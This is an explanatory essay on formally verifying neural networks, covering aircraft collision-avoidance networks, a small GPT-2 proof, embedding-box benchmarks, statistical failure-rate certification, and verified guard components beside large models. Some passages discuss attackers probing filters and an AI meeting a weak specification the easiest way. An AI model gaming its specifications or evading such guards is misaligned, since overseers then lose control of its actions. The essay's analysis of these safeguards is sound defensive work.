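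Somani trained a model with components that suit a solver, removed its normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with short symbolic programs. After these changes, a path of three connections was enough to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The solver checked this path on 1,280 fixed prompts in 67 seconds. Running the model on those prompts would also have tested the choice, but the solver proved in addition that small shifts in the model's final internal values do not change it.

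The result depends heavily on the task. Choosing the right closing bracket is almost the same problem, yet an exact version needed all 144 attention heads. Somani also had to design the model to suit the proof, so the result does not apply to GPT-2 itself or to prompts outside the list.

### Knowing what to prove

A verifier needs a statement to prove, however large a network it can handle. For ACAS Xu, engineers can require the networks to agree with the lookup table in every grid state. Most requests to a language model have no such reference answer, and a list of the right replies to every request would leave little need for the model. Some tasks have an independent standard, such as the rules that determine whether a chess move is legal, but they are a small part of what people use these models for.

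Katz and colleagues wrote their properties as inequalities, so Reluplex did not need the table. The GPT-2 result also uses inequalities, since it requires one token's score to stay above all the others.

The requirement "the reply must not help anyone make a poison" has no known translation of this kind. Whether a reply helps depends on what the reader already knows and what other information is available. The same paragraph might be useful to a poisoner, a doctor and a novelist.

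Robustness is easier to express, and proving it would be useful. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5–20% of cases. A proof could rule out such switches for a given request and set of changes, but a model that always complied would also satisfy the property being proved.

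### Why a box of embeddings is not a meaning

The contest's safeNLP benchmark tries to express meaning in numbers. It has two small classifiers, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. Its developers create each check in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the network should recognise, and generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
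2. Use Sentence-BERT, a separate network, to turn the variants into embeddings, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers each.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Ask the verifier whether the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

The classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 nodes, so the checks are easy for the best tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 checks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

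The difficulty is in the third step. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and two variants of "Are you a robot?" were at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The smallest box containing both also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). One of these points might belong to "Are you a doctor?" and the other to no sentence at all. A third variant of the original question might be at (1.2, 0.5), outside the box.

A proof about the box can therefore cover sentences that mean something different and miss sentences that mean the same thing. A counterexample is also hard to interpret because it may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 counterexamples do not show that the classifiers got 662 sentences wrong. The problem is worse with 30 numbers, because a box then has about a billion corners and a limited set of variants can be close to only a few of them.

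The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, the network that maps each sentence to an embedding. ACAS Xu has no equivalent step. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so every point in a box of input values describes an encounter, though some are unlikely.

### Whole replies and fixed weights

An ACAS Xu network chooses among five advisories, and "strong left" always means the same turn. A language model such as GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, but comparing more options only adds computation. Defining a harmful output is harder, because a reply is a long series of these choices and a single token is rarely harmful or harmless on its own.

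For some requirements, a program can search efficiently through a language model's possible replies. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a tool called BEAVER that explores the texts a model can generate under *prefix-closed* constraints. A constraint is prefix-closed if every beginning of an acceptable text is also acceptable. A ban on a particular word is prefix-closed, so the search can abandon a reply as soon as the word appears. A requirement that the reply be accurate is not, because a later sentence can correct an earlier one. Exploring the possible replies to one prompt also doesn't show how the model responds to other prompts.

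Fixed weights are the only advantage that language models largely share with the ACAS Xu networks. A proof about a model remains valid until the developer changes the weights, and the new version then needs a new proof. But the instructions, documents and search results in a model's input can change its behaviour as much as new weights would, so a proof would have to cover all of them.

### From the output to the world

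An advisory matters because of how the aircraft then flies, and simple equations describe that flight. When designers know such equations, they can build them into the network they verify. A contest benchmark called cersyve does this for control tasks with two to six variables. Its checks test whether a proposed safe region is safe and whether the system always stays inside it. Three tools settled all 12 checks.

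Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach to much more capable AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, is among the authors. The proposal has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *specification* of which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

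$$\text{for every } s\in S_0 \text{ and } w\in W,\quad \text{the run from } s \text{ under } w \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

where $S_0$ contains the permitted starting states, $W$ the ways in which the model allows the world to behave, and $\varphi$ is the specification. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of a violation.

The closed-loop research on ACAS Xu follows this pattern. In Bak and Tran's analysis, for example, $W$ contains only intruders that fly straight at a constant speed, and $\varphi$ is the property that no near mid-air collision occurs.

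Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the world model is the obstacle. A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of how an AI system affects a human body or a society, and nobody could measure the starting state of either in enough detail.

The aircraft studies give this objection some support. Two aircraft in flight are about as simple as a safety-critical physical system gets, yet the VCAS proof no longer held when pilots responded late, and the HCAS proof no longer held when there were small errors in the turn rates. If proofs are this sensitive for two aircraft, a proof about an economy seems far out of reach.

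Supporters can reply that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will, so designers can allow for uncertainty by making $W$ larger. Julian and Kochenderfer did this when they allowed a range of accelerations. But enlarging $W$ makes the guarantee harder to prove, and eventually makes it false. If $W$ has to cover human behaviour, making it large enough to be credible might leave no useful system that is provably safe.

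A more promising approach is to choose tasks for which the world model is nearly exact. For example, whether a program sorts a list correctly depends on the rules of its programming language, which people can write down in full. A language model could write both the program and a proof that it is correct. A small checker would reject a bad proof, so nobody would have to verify the language model itself.

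AI systems that write proofs reduce the effort this takes, and they can also help build the verifiers. Vibecheck, a verifier written mostly with an AI programming tool, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 checks in the contest's main track, 56 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN. The verifier is the fastest-improving part of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues.

An AI system could also draft the world model and the specification, but those are harder to check. Engineers can test a world model against observations, but only in situations they have observed. A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification expresses what people want. For example, even a network that ignores its inputs can satisfy many of the ten ACAS Xu properties. An AI system that searched for the easiest way to meet a weak specification might find a similar solution.

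### Certifying a failure rate instead

Levy and Perl propose limiting the probability of failure instead of seeking certainty. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer would then run a statistical test to show that the system meets that rate. The authority's decision is a value judgement, like the choice of a speed limit, and under this procedure it is made public before anyone measures the system.

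The local version of their test, RoMA, works as follows:

1. Make many small random changes to an input and run the network on each result.
2. Record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and transform them if they do not.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold.

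A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights, so an outside body could test a commercial model. On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

That accuracy is far from what rare failures require. Levy and Perl use an emergency braking system as their example, with an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion per hour. They suggest Hoeffding's inequality for calculating the number of samples, which gives

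$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

for a margin of error $t$ and a confidence of $1-\alpha$. With a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, $n$ is about $2.3\times10^{18}$. At a million samples per second, the test would take around 73,000 years. A simpler test that allows no failures at all would need about 4.6 billion samples, provided that each one represents an independent hour of driving.

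RoMA can estimate the rate of rare failures from far fewer samples by fitting a normal distribution to the scores, but only if the distribution also fits extreme scores that the samples never reached. When language models were given inputs with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, but the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of an exhaustive count. Levy and Perl accept that such a result cannot support a formal certificate.

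Their certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the declared range. The exclusion is reasonable for glare on a camera, because nobody chooses the glare to cause a crash. It is a much greater limitation for a language model that anyone can use, since some users try prompt after prompt until one works.

### A small verified component beside a large model

Another option is to leave the large model unverified and put a small component between it and the outside world. For example, suppose a language model can make payments from a company's account. A short program keeps a running total $T$ and approves a payment $p$ only if

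$$T+p\le L$$

where $L$ is a fixed limit. The total starts at zero and every approved payment keeps it at or below $L$, so the model can never spend more than that. The proof takes two lines and holds for any model, however large or unreliable.

The guarantee holds only if every payment must go through the program, the program reads the amounts correctly, the model cannot alter the program, and refusing a payment is safe. The proof does not show that the payments are sensible or honest, because the program checks only their amounts.

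A collision-avoidance system could use the same design. Teuber and colleagues checked in advance whether a network always follows proven rules for vertical advisories. A component could instead apply those rules in flight and replace any advisory that breaks them. It would have to measure the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and its guarantee would depend on limits on sensor errors, the pilot's delay and the intruder's movements.

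Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range and switches to a fallback. An aircraft cannot slow down and stop as a car often can, and flying straight on may be the most dangerous choice, so the designers would have to prove that the fallback is safe too.

In both the payment and the aircraft examples, the component can measure the quantity that determines whether an action is safe. A filter for harmful text has no such quantity to measure. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of safeNLP suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs to larger language systems. But such a filter would measure only where a sentence's embedding lies, and a proof about a box of embeddings does not show that every dangerous request falls inside the box.

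Developers could still measure how often the filter misses dangerous requests in a large test set. The average would apply to requests like those in the test, so it could help estimate the risk from careless users. But an attacker would look for requests that the filter misses, and could send the same one many times.
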